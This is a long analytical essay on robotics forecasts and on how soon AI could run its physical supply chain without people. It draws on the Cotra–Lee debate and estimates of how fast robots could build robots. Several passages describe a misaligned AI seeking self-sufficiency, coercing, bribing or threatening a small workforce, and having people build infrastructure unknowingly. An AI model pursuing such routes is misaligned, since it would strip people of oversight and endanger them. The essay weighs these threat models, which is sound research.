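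Roughly 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. If each runs for 20 hours a day at 40% of a person's pace, which is in the middle of the range UBTech admits to for its own humanoid, it does eight hours of human work a day. The 4,000 robots would then replace at most about 4,000 workers, and fewer after allowing for breakdowns and trials. Many of the robots that went elsewhere use up human labour instead of supplying it, because people have to steer them to record training data.

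Shipments overstate the work robots do today, because some robots are bought to dance or to collect data. A better model could put these robots to work in warehouses without any change in shipments, if their hands and motors were good enough. Shipments may therefore be a fair guide to how much a better model could take over at once, but a great many of the machines counted are too small for warehouse work, and the cheapest are little more than toys.

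In the long run, the size of the robot fleet equals yearly output multiplied by how many years a robot lasts. With Todd's figure of three years, building 10 million humanoids a year would sustain a fleet of 30 million. Lee's guess about how long robots would take to spread started at a fleet of 100 million. Sustaining that many would take more than 33 million new robots a year if they lasted three years, or 10 million if they lasted ten.

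## The record of robotics forecasts

People have been predicting when robots will do human work for at least sixty years, and nearly all of the best-known predictions were too early. Lee relies on this history when he estimates that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away. He infers that because robotics has always disappointed, it will disappoint again.

Lists of failed predictions tend to leave out successes, though, such as robot arms and robot vacuum cleaners, which sell in large numbers. The inference from past failures to future ones also holds only if whatever held back earlier robots will hold back the next ones.

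### From Unimate to Pepper

In 1961 General Motors put the first industrial robot, an arm called Unimate, to work handling hot metal parts. Four years later Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Robot arms spread through car factories in that time, but only to jobs engineers had laid out for them. In the early 1980s companies such as Heathkit and Androbot sold household robots that could roll around and, in some cases, talk. They couldn't do housework, and few people bought them.

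Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecasts on estimates of how much computing it would take to match the nervous systems of various animals, and when computers that fast would be cheap enough to put in a robot. In Scientific American in 1999, he predicted that by 2010 human-sized robots with abilities like a lizard's would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He also predicted that machines would match the human intellect by 2040. Computers got faster roughly on schedule, but robots' skills did not keep up. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by 2002, but Epoch AI still lists taking out the rubbish among the tasks robots can do only in a laboratory under severe constraints.

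Honda unveiled its humanoid ASIMO in 2000 and hoped such robots would one day help people at home. ASIMO was eventually able to climb stairs and run, but Honda ended its development in 2018 without putting it on general sale.

In his 2007 article "A Robot in Every Home", Bill Gates compared robotics to the personal computer industry of the 1970s. He gave no date himself but cited two from others. A South Korean ministry hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013, and Japan's robot association expected personal robots to be a $50 billion industry by 2025. Makers built about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, and would have had to charge about $1,500 for each to reach $50 billion, several times the price of an ordinary robot vacuum. Household robots did become common, but most only clean floors.

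After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the American defence research agency DARPA held a contest for robots that could work in a disaster area. The robots had to drive a car, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs while people directed them over a deliberately poor connection. At the 2015 final, three teams completed all eight tasks. The winning robot took about 45 minutes, and several others fell over.

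Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded in 2008, built robots that worked, but it closed in 2018 after sales fell short of what it needed. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the company delivered thousands of robots with arms and a torso but no legs, mostly to factories. One ran for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, so at least some robot arms can last.

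SoftBank's Pepper, a talking humanoid on wheels, went on sale in Japan in 2015, and the first 1,000 sold out in a minute. SoftBank made about 27,000, then stopped production in 2020 because too few customers found a lasting use for the robot. That total is higher than the number of humanoids the research firms counted worldwide in 2025. Buyers still want many of today's robots for the jobs Pepper had, such as greeting visitors.

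### Tesla's dates for Optimus

According to Morris (2024), Elon Musk said in April 2024 that Optimus humanoids would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and that deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025. By July he had changed the date for the factory robots to 2025 and for large-scale production for other companies to 2026.

heise online's *Optimus Bot* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Musk still wanted to build at least 5,000 that year, but Tesla later cut the target to 2,000, partly because of problems with the hands. Nearly eight months into the year it had built a few hundred, according to Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025). Both articles rely on reporting by The Information. The research firms' figures for the whole year imply between 130 and 800, so Tesla reached between 3 and 16% of its original target.

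Musk expected the first deliveries to customers in about a year when he made the April 2024 forecast, and still did in October 2026, when he expected them in 2027.

Brooks notes that in October 2025 Musk promised 500 driverless Tesla taxis in Austin by the end of the year. IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30* reports that about 30 were operating there on 31 December.

But Musk sometimes misses a deadline and still reaches the target later. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted Tesla to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla reached that rate about six months late and went on to sell millions of the cars. In January 2026 Musk said that early production of Optimus and Tesla's new taxi would be "agonizingly slow" before it became very fast.

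### Brooks's scorecard and a survey about laundry

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most of them give a year before which he thought something would not happen. After eight years he judged that they had held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. For example, he had thought a laboratory might show a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside someone's front door as early as 2025, but he knows of no laboratory that has. In July 2026 he announced in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he would keep the yearly updates but separate them from the original tables, partly because few of the dates are still in the future.

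His scorecard also includes 20 predictions that executives made around 2017 about self-driving cars. The deadlines for 18 of them have passed, and Brooks counts none as fulfilled, even late.

Brooks's own record is less impressive than it sounds. He scores his predictions himself, and a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the thing happens early, so someone who always names a distant year will rarely be wrong. The clearest test went against him. He had said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but he accepts that Waymo, Google's sister company, had something very like it in San Francisco in 2024. He doesn't count this as a plain miss, because remote staff help the cars. That is a fair complaint about what the companies had promised, but a taxi driver who relied on his date would have faced competition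 much sooner than expected.

Researchers who don't sell robots have been too optimistic as well. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee. The median answer was five to six years, or about 2022. Robots can now fold T-shirts fairly reliably, but no published result clearly meets the survey's standard for both quality and speed.

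### Forecasts that were too low

In October 2024, ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* forecast that companies would ship 1,000 humanoids in 2025. The research firms' three later counts ranged from 13,000 to 18,000, so even the lowest count was 13 times the forecast, which looked only 14 months ahead. Bank of America's forecast of 18,000 for 2025, reported in Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*, was much closer and matched the highest count.

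Analysts have since raised their estimates. *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects makers to produce 75,000 humanoids in 2026 and 890,000 in 2030, more than triple its earlier forecast for 2030. Chen (2026) reports in *China's robot rush* that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China because the industry was growing faster than expected.

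Some of the new forecasts may be too high. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecast sales of 90,000 in 2026. Counterpoint had counted about 38,000 by the end of September, including roughly 16,000 in the third quarter. Reaching Goldman Sachs's figure would take another 37,000 in the last three months, and reaching Bank of America's would take another 52,000.

Boring forecasts have done well. Deloitte predicted slow growth for industrial robots in 2020, and yearly sales have stayed at around 500,000 since 2021.

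### Driverless taxis came late and then grew

Brooks first saw film of a self-driving car at a 1987 talk about a vehicle running on a motorway near Munich. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he recalls riding in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in San Francisco to everyone in 2024, 37 years after that talk.

Waymo then grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In January 2026 Brooks thought Waymo had a good chance of keeping its promise to double from five cities to ten that year. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September, so Waymo was ahead of its own schedule, which is unusual for a robotics company.

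The cars also appear to be safe. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives Waymo's figures for 271 million miles without a driver. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made the comparison itself, but the difference is large.

People still do a good deal of the work for driverless cars. Brooks describes an app that pays them about $20 to help stranded cars, for instance by shutting a door that a passenger left open. Figures from California's regulator suggest that the cars need remote help much less often than every few miles, a common belief that Brooks repeats. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles from July to September, or about one every 206 miles.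 The true rate could be higher if cars sometimes ask for advice without stopping.

Robots that rarely need human help on average can still fail when many need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dead traffic lights. The cars could treat these as stop signs but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that cars waiting for a reply blocked junctions. A humanoid fleet with one remote operator for every 13 robots would have the same problem if one unexpected event left them all needing help.

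Waymo's growth has also been uneven. Rides in California in September were up 50% on a year earlier, but the cars drove 47.9% of their miles that quarter without a passenger. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that California banned the cars from its freeways in November after three drove into a construction zone. Waymo then suspended paid freeway trips everywhere, for the second time that year.

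Starship's delivery robots are a less encouraging precedent. About six years before his debate with Cotra, Lee watched these small wheeled boxes bring students lunch at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but in late 2025 it still had fewer than 3,000 robots. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins slowed it down, and he doesn't think it needed any technological breakthrough.

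### Capability, reliability, cost and demand

These forecasts went wrong for different reasons. A robot may be unable to do the job, do it too unreliably, cost too much, or have no buyers.

| Forecast | Result | Error | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines do any human work by 1985 | Not yet | Far too optimistic | Capability |
| Moravec, 1999: robots do several chores by 2010 | One chore, vacuuming | Too optimistic | Capability |
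| AI researchers, 2016: laundry by about 2022 | Partly met in 2026 | Too optimistic | Capability |
| Executives, about 2017: 18 dates for self-driving cars | None met | Too optimistic | Reliability |
| Brooks, 2018: no unrestricted driverless taxis before 2032 | Waymo by 2024, with remote help | Too pessimistic | Reliability |
| SoftBank, 2015: a lasting market for Pepper | About 27,000 made | Too optimistic | Demand |
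| Lee, about 2020: Starship's robots soon everywhere | Under 3,000 by late 2025 | Too optimistic | Cost |
| ABI Research, 2024: 1,000 humanoids in 2025 | 13,000 to 18,000 | Far too low | Demand |
| Omdia, 2024: 38,000 humanoids in 2030 | Passed in 2026 | Far too low | Demand |
| Bank of America: 18,000 humanoids in 2025 | 13,000 to 18,000 | Close | |
| Tesla, 2025: 5,000 Optimus robots that year | 130 to 800 | Far too high | Capability |
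| Holson, 2025: household tasks beyond current methods | Robots did many within about three months, about half the time | Too pessimistic | Capability |

Holson's forecast of what robots could do was wrong in the opposite direction from earlier ones. Reliability has been the hardest to predict. Lee says that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could work out how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Developers can usually see how to fix common failures, but rare ones may each have a different cause.

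Cost is more predictable, at least for building robots. Lee accepts that once production is growing, it is fairly easy to calculate how far prices will fall. Bank of America Institute estimates that the parts of a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. It also lists expensive repairs among the obstacles, and the price of parts doesn't show how often robots will need repairs.

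Low demand for past robots only weakly supports the embodiment objection. Pepper's buyers lost interest because it could do so little, and a robot that could do most manual work would not have that problem. A delivery robot's profits would matter to a misaligned AI only indirectly, because they affect how many robots people build for the AI to take over.

### Whether pretrained models break the pattern

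The best argument that robots do end the claim that AI is safe because it has no body is that newer robots avoid one cause of the earlier failures. Engineers had to program Unimate and its successors for each job, so success at one job helped little with the next. A robot foundation model can reuse what it has learned on new jobs. Figure's robots finished more than half of their trials in unfamiliar homes, which no earlier generation of home robots came close to doing. The parts are better too. In a 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks himself called this a golden age for putting robots to work, because smartphones and electric scooters had made cameras, motion sensors, motors and batteries cheap.

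However, earlier robots often failed for reasons other than capability, and capability is what pretrained models have improved most. Mint's *Chinas humanoid robot investment set to accelerate* reports on a Morgan Stanley study in which a newer model's success rate on one benchmark rose from 19.6% to 41.2%. That is fast progress, but the robot still fails more often than it succeeds, and Morgan Stanley expects only small-scale commercial use in selected jobs in 2027. Brooks says a slide from a talk he gave in 1998 is pretty much the sales pitch of today's humanoid companies.

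When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten the usual decades to ten years, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake". The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't prove the reader wrong, because sceptics could have used the same argument to dismiss language models. These models have probably broken the pattern for capability in short tasks. Nobody has yet published a long enough record of general-purpose robots doing varied work to show that the models have also broken it for reliability.

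### Forecasts still open

Several forecasts about these robots can be checked over the next decade. Denain and Rivière released a series of questions about the future of robotics alongside their study of production. The questions are on Metaculus, a site where anyone can give a probability and later see how accurate it was. An older Metaculus question is about when the first general AI will arrive. To qualify, a system must, among other things, be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

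Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. This will be hard to check, because he sets no threshold for "pathetic" and says dexterity may improve markedly before then. His older prediction is easier to check. He said that no home robot able to handle steps and clutter would be on sale before 2030, even at a high price.

Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 humanoid shipments in China in 2030, according to Global Times, and Bank of America Institute forecasts 1.2 million worldwide that year. Brooks mentions a humanoid company's chief executive who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Bank of America Institute's yearly figures up to 2030 total only 2.9 million robots worldwide, so its forecast and the chief executive's can't both be right.

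### How much delay to add

One way to use the record is to compare how long people expected to wait with how long they did wait. If a forecaster expects to wait h years and the usual ratio is k, a better estimate of the wait is

$$T = k \times h$$

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's household robot, from 1999 | 11 years | 27 years so far | Over 2.4 |
| Laundry survey, from 2016 | 5.6 years | 10 years so far | Over 1.7 |
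| General Motors' driverless city taxis, from late 2017 | About 2 years | About 6.5 years, for Waymo's | About 3 |
| Optimus deliveries to customers, from April 2024 | About 1 year | About 3 years, if they begin in 2027 | About 3 |
| 5,000 Model 3 cars a week, from July 2017 | 5 months | 11 months | About 2 |

General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch its taxis in 2019. In 2024 it shut down the subsidiary that ran them, so the delay was much worse for its investors than the table suggests.

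When a developer promises that a robot will do real work reliably, it seems reasonable to expect the wait to be two to three times as long as promised. If a company promises a general household robot in three years, we should expect it in six to nine. People remember spectacular delays, which biases the ratios in the table upward, but some of the waits aren't over, which biases them downward. We should also leave perhaps a 10 or 20% chance that the robot arrives on time, because Holson's challenge and Waymo's expansion both went faster than well-informed people expected.

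The same multiplier shouldn't be applied to analysts' shipment forecasts, which have been wrong in both directions, or to Lee's 50-year forecast, which already allows for past delays. Doubling or tripling Cotra's ten years would give 20 or 30, but she isn't selling robots, and she assumes large increases in AI's general intelligence, which have no precedent in the record. The record supports adding three to six years to a three-year promise, but it alone doesn't justify extending it to 50 years, so Lee's forecast also depends on his arguments about hands, repairs and the variety of physical work.

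## What it would take for AI to run its physical supply without people

Even if an AI controlled 30 million working humanoids, the fleet that building 10 million a year would sustain, it would depend on whoever supplied the robots. Replacing a worn gear in a robot's hip takes a machine that cuts steel to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, a furnace to make the steel, a mine for the ore, and electricity at every stage. The cutting machine, the furnace and the mining equipment wear out too, and the chips the AI needs to run on eventually fail.

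An AI with full warehouses could run on spare parts for months or years without a working mine. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets a harder test. It defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To stay switched on, the AIs would have to direct robots that maintain and eventually replace the power supply and the data centres. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they could gain no more this way, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Over a longer period, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect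 themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

AI could have all the necessary skills and still fail this test. If people still ran the power stations, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots to take over before the power failed. Cotra thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate, and that regulation, habit and physical obstacles will delay self-sufficiency by no more than a couple of years once AI has the skills. She thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, and might exist within five.

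### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In another post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names three thresholds in the automation of any sector. A sector reaches adequacy once its machines could produce anything at all without people. It reaches parity once removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people would, and supremacy once removing the people would increase output.

Machines cannot yet farm without people. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, because people still have to operate the machines. The two losses add up to more than 100% because most of the output depends on both.

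Cotra applies the same thresholds to AI production, which covers chip plants, the companies that equip them, power stations and everything else that goes into making and running AI. Suppose people and AI together produce 100 units a year. With invented figures, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 90 |
| Adequacy | 3 | 60 |
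| Parity | 45 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 10 |

AI would be self-sufficient only if machines working without people produced more units than wore out. If they produced 3 units a year while 20 wore out, they would have reached adequacy, but the AI population would shrink. AI would become self-sufficient somewhere after adequacy and perhaps well before supremacy. We might not notice when it did, because nobody would hand over the world's chip plants to test whether AI could barely run them.

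Cotra expects AI research to pass these thresholds first, reaching supremacy in roughly five years. The resulting AIs would probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots and chip plants, from far less data. After that, she writes, automating AI production would "mainly be a matter of rolling out AI to enough places" and making enough actuators. Lee's objections are mostly about how much work this would take.

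### Repair and the last 1% of tasks

Lee's median of 50 years includes the 10 to 20 he allows for going from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or more robots. So the prototype would be 30 to 40 years away, unless he expects the robots to spend decades unable to do some essential jobs. Since he thinks AI could have the necessary intelligence much sooner, most of the wait must come from the physical side.

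Repair is one obstacle. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said that ordinary manufacturing has nothing like the body's ability to heal. He compared this to flight, where aircraft outperform birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch.

An AI could replace broken robots instead of repairing them. Lee accepts that this would work for a fleet of a thousand, but it would not work for a large fleet of fragile robots. A fleet of 30 million would need more than 1.5 billion replacements a year if each robot lasted a week, but only 10 million if each lasted three years. So robots don't have to last as long as people, but each one has to do much more work in its lifetime than it takes to build and maintain it.

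Lee also expects people to keep a small part of most jobs. A machine bolted to a factory floor is usually cheaper and tougher than a humanoid robot, and can do 95 to 99% of the work if someone sets a box of parts beside it. Other jobs require people to climb telephone poles or enter crawl spaces to connect cables. A company that has automated 99% of a job may see little profit in automating the rest, so progress could stall just short of self-sufficiency.

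Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will do those remaining tasks, and she compares them to language models. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods, but training one kind of model on a very broad range of text automated coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Robot foundation models have begun to show some of this breadth, but they almost always failed at new goals in *RoboDojo*'s simulation, so robots are still far from doing the last 1% of tasks.

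In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that a few unautomated tasks would matter less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. With Lee's 1%, it could grow 100-fold.

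This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the last 1% of tasks would prevent rapid growth, though an accountant in Ohio whose work is automated can't easily take a mining job in Chile. But it doesn't show that AI could do without people. If the remaining tasks were essential, an economy 100 times larger than ours would still stop when the people doing them stopped.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

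Lee's other main argument is about tacit knowledge, which people have but have never put into words. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

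Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI on these jobs, because automating them is profitable. She also argued that a sufficiently general AI could pick up an unfamiliar job as a capable newcomer would, by reading, doing it badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

They then disagreed about the profit in automating chip plants. Clara Collier, the moderator, thought a plant that ran itself would be hugely valuable. Lee wasn't sure, because he supposed that plants had already automated most routine work and kept people mainly to fix machines. Replacing those people would save wages without making the plant much faster. Cotra answered that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. If a shortage of experts limits new plants, as Collier suggested it does in the United States, there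 is a strong reason to teach AI what those experts know.

Lee's thought experiment is harsher than the likely case, because it removes the experts before anyone can learn from them. An AI would more probably work beside them for years, and a misaligned AI that planned to do without people would have good reason to learn from them. Learning by trial and error once they were gone would be slow, because a wafer takes months to pass through an advanced plant. Collier also argued that chip plants depend on thousands of obscure suppliers that have much less to gain from automation. Cotra again answered by pointing to general-purpose robots, so her forecast depends heavily on them.

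### How many people AI needs now

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee didn't object. For scale, the American standards agency NIST reports that 15.2 million people worked in US manufacturing in 2022, though most of them made nothing for AI. Cotra wants someone to go through chip and power production step by step and record what people do and what machines do, but nobody seems to have done this.

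The answer also depends on how much AI there is to sustain. A misaligned AI might accept running far fewer copies of itself, which would need less power and fewer new chips. But the number of people needed would not fall in proportion, because making even a few chips takes a complete chip plant and all its suppliers.

Cotra's suggestion that a thousand people might be enough assumed millions of robots, with a few people doing the work the robots couldn't, as in today's most automated factories. Lee thought that work would be spread across too many places, and some arithmetic supports him. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours a week, so a thousand people could cover only about 240 posts. That might be enough for a few large sites, but not for all the mines, power lines and factories needed to make a chip.

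Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch for. Cotra would look for better robot hands, growing production, and more automation in chip plants and power stations. Lee would look at the cost, durability and number of humanoid robots, and said a rapid increase in their number would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Humanoid shipments are growing fast, but by Counterpoint's count few of the robots go to factories or warehouses, so the growth is only weak evidence against him.

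Lee's doubts about durability and scattered tasks seem well founded, and they make ten years look optimistic. They are much weaker support for 50 years if AI has the necessary intelligence in ten, because it could then help design the robots and run the factories. How much difference that would make depends on how fast robots could build more robots.

### Human workers directed by AI

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, expect physical production to speed up before robots can do most of the work. Their 2025 paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, describes three stages: human workers directed by AI, then robot factories that need no people, and finally nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things.

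In the first stage, an AI advises each worker in real time, much as in the society of cameras and earpieces that Cotra and Lee discussed. The AI also looks for improvements to whole factories and coordinates large projects by tracking everyone's progress and adjusting the plan as work proceeds. This stage requires advances in AI's thinking but not in robotics, so it could begin comparatively soon.

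Davidson and Hadshar estimate, in what they describe as a rough research note, that AI could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for making ordinary workers as productive as the best ones, three for making ordinary companies as well run as the best, and two for moving office workers into manual jobs, then round the resulting twelve down to ten. Tenfold looks high. The first two factors probably overlap, since good workers are part of what makes a company well run. An AI also can't give an old factory the machines of a new one just by advising its staff.

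Even a smaller gain would matter for the embodiment objection. Premise 2 would still be true, because every movement would need a willing person. But if a worker refused, an AI could replace them with almost anyone, and it could use the extra output to build robots.

### How fast robots could build robots

In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. No single robot has to copy itself, because a whole set of factories makes the robots together, some making parts for the machines that make the robots' parts. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of such a system in two ways.

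The first compares the value of factories with the value of what they make. If physical capital worth K adds value V each year, then the time it takes to produce its own worth is

$$T = \frac{K}{V}$$

Value added is the worth of the goods minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. For American manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, but they must mean trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the government series, gives $5.464 trillion of fixed assets. The trade association NAM's *Manufacturing Real GDP Grew in Q4 2022* (2023) gives value added at an annual rate of $2.895 trillion in the last quarter. The slip doesn't affect the ratio of capital to value added, which is 2.1 years with Davidson and Hadshar's figures and 1.9 years with those from CEIC and NAM.

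Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Large factories often take more than a year to build, although companies in a hurry have built them faster. Labour makes up roughly half the cost of production, and robots would cost money too, but they could work day and night. Davidson and Hadshar think the longer hours outweigh the labour costs. They also think very capable AI managing the factories could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

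This method's main weakness is that most factories can't make factories. More than a quarter of the capital, $1,488 billion, belongs to makers of chemical products, and a shampoo plant, for example, can't produce another shampoo plant. The ratio also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the manufacturers.

The other method asks how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume a robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, so it does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it repays that in

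$$\frac{100{,}000}{240{,}000} \approx 0.42 \text{ years, or 5 months}$$

This figure is much too low, as they explain. A robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, since a company normally spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every two years, the factories would have to double too, and each robot would have to cover five times as much of the factory's cost. Even if the factory accounted for the robot's whole price, the robot would then cost $500,000, close to the $480,000 of work it does in two years. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks, which might be impossible. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. AI could then lower it to about a year by replacing the engineers and managers, who might account for half the cost of a robot.

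This method's result depends heavily on the robot's assumed price and speed. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot and a wage of $30 an hour, and gets a payback time of six weeks. A $100,000 robot that works at 40% of a person's pace would take far longer than five months to pay for itself. The wage would also fall as robots became common. Davidson and Hadshar rightly give this method less weight. They conclude in the main text that the first doublings would take on the order of a year, but end their appendix with "a few years".

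If the number of robots doubled every year, going from 100,000 to 100 million would take ten years, which is no faster than the lower end of Lee's range. Davidson and Hadshar expect a quicker start because people would help and existing factories could switch to making robots, although shortages of gears would limit this at first.

Growth could then speed up as experience makes robots cheaper. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, nine doublings would take five and a quarter years instead of nine years. They think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, but this assumes that mines, factories and power stations would also get cheaper to build.

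### Input-output tables

Binder avoids the problem of the shampoo plant by counting what each industry needs from the others. The US government's input-output tables for 2017 record this for 402 industries, and companion tables record their buildings and equipment. The method is easiest to see with a single product that people use to make more of itself. If each unit of output uses up a units of material and needs b units of equipment, and a fraction δ of the equipment wears out each year, then the fastest possible growth rate is

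$$g = \frac{1-a}{b} - \delta$$

With a = 0.4, b = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the growth rate g is 0.9 a year, and the doubling time, 0.69 divided by g, is about nine months. With 402 industries, we also have to find the mix that grows fastest, using a method worked out by the mathematician John von Neumann. That mix is heavy on machinery, metals and construction.

| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, value added over capital | 2.1 years, or about 1 after corrections |
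| Davidson and Hadshar, robot payback | 5 months, or about 1 year after corrections |
| Binder, 2017 production methods | About 1 year |
| Binder, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Binder, with half of output reinvested | 20 months |

Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calculates that the economy would still double in just over two years even if robots and computing were ten times as expensive as in his central case and factories were used no more intensively than today. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which allows production methods to change, estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

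Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was one of two people who suggested their first method. His calculation is still the better one because it includes the mines and power stations. It also explains why growth is so much slower today. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and more factories would be of little use without more workers.

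These speeds apply to an economy already arranged for growth. Binder thinks that, starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double. Electricity would take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again, while robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years.

Chips could be a harder limit. A reader of Part 1 argued that advanced chip production is so complex, and takes so long to expand, that it could hold everything else back. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital involved and that companies could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity, but he admitted he hadn't studied this in detail. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chips would be much easier to make in large numbers. An AI short of advanced chips might use those and run more slowly.

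Binder's calculation assumes AI that can already do people's work at a competitive cost, and he thinks such AI could operate robots too. Lee could therefore accept every number in the table and still keep his 50-year figure, because he doubts that robots will be able to do all the work soon. A reader commenting on a Forethought podcast about Binder's research made a similar point, that it shows rapid growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

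### Routes that need few humanoids

An AI might not need many humanoids if specialised machines could do most of the work. Binder's automated economy is mostly robot arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and arms on wheeled bases. He points out that people have farmed and welded with artificial hands made of two hooks on a cable, so simple grippers can do a lot when they are controlled well. New factories could also fix tools directly to robot arms, so the robots would not need fingers. Davidson and Hadshar expect humanoids to matter most at the beginning, because people designed existing equipment for human bodies.

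If AI took this route, the number of humanoids would be a poor guide to how close it was to self-sufficiency. But this route answers Lee only if the specialised machines can also maintain one another, because otherwise people would still have to fetch parts and fix machines that jam.

An AI could also leave the last tasks to a small group of people who helped it willingly or under threat. Cotra thinks this becomes a serious danger once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people. She mentions the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which a misaligned AI gets people to build the infrastructure it needs without their knowing why. A thousand people would be much easier to watch, bribe or threaten than ten million. But each would be harder to replace, so a few who refused or sabotaged the work could seriously harm the AI.

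The last route is speculative. Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI could skip most of the robots by directing people and laboratory machines to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes the final form of such technology as atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would put each atom where the design requires it. Living things show that part of this, fast self-copying, is possible. Some bacteria double in hours, and fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days.

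But no organism makes chips or power stations, and nobody has shown how to design one that would. Lee doesn't rule out such an organism, though he thinks it could take decades to develop. Cotra is reluctant to give the idea a very low probability, because she expects AI far more intelligent than people to discover new technology quickly. The early work would still have to happen in laboratories like Ginkgo's, which depend on their staff.

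## How slow robotics would have to be for the physical limit to matter

Lee expects AI to need people for about another 50 years, and Cotra for about ten. Neither forecast shows how much protection the physical bottleneck gives, because that also depends on when AI could first plan competently against people. The window is the time between the two dates:

$$W = R - P$$

R is the year AI could do without human physical labour, and P is the year it could make a long plan against people and adjust the plan when they fight back. The physical limit matters only if the window between them, W = R − P, is long enough for people to use. If robots are ready before such a planner exists, W is negative, and the lack of a body never gets in the planner's way. If W is only a few months, it is too short for people to do much with.

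Robots first have to become able to do most manual work, in a year we can call C, and then factories have to build enough of them. If factories now build N₀ robots a year, AI would need N a year, and output doubles every D years, then

$$R = C + D \log_2 \frac{N}{N_0}$$

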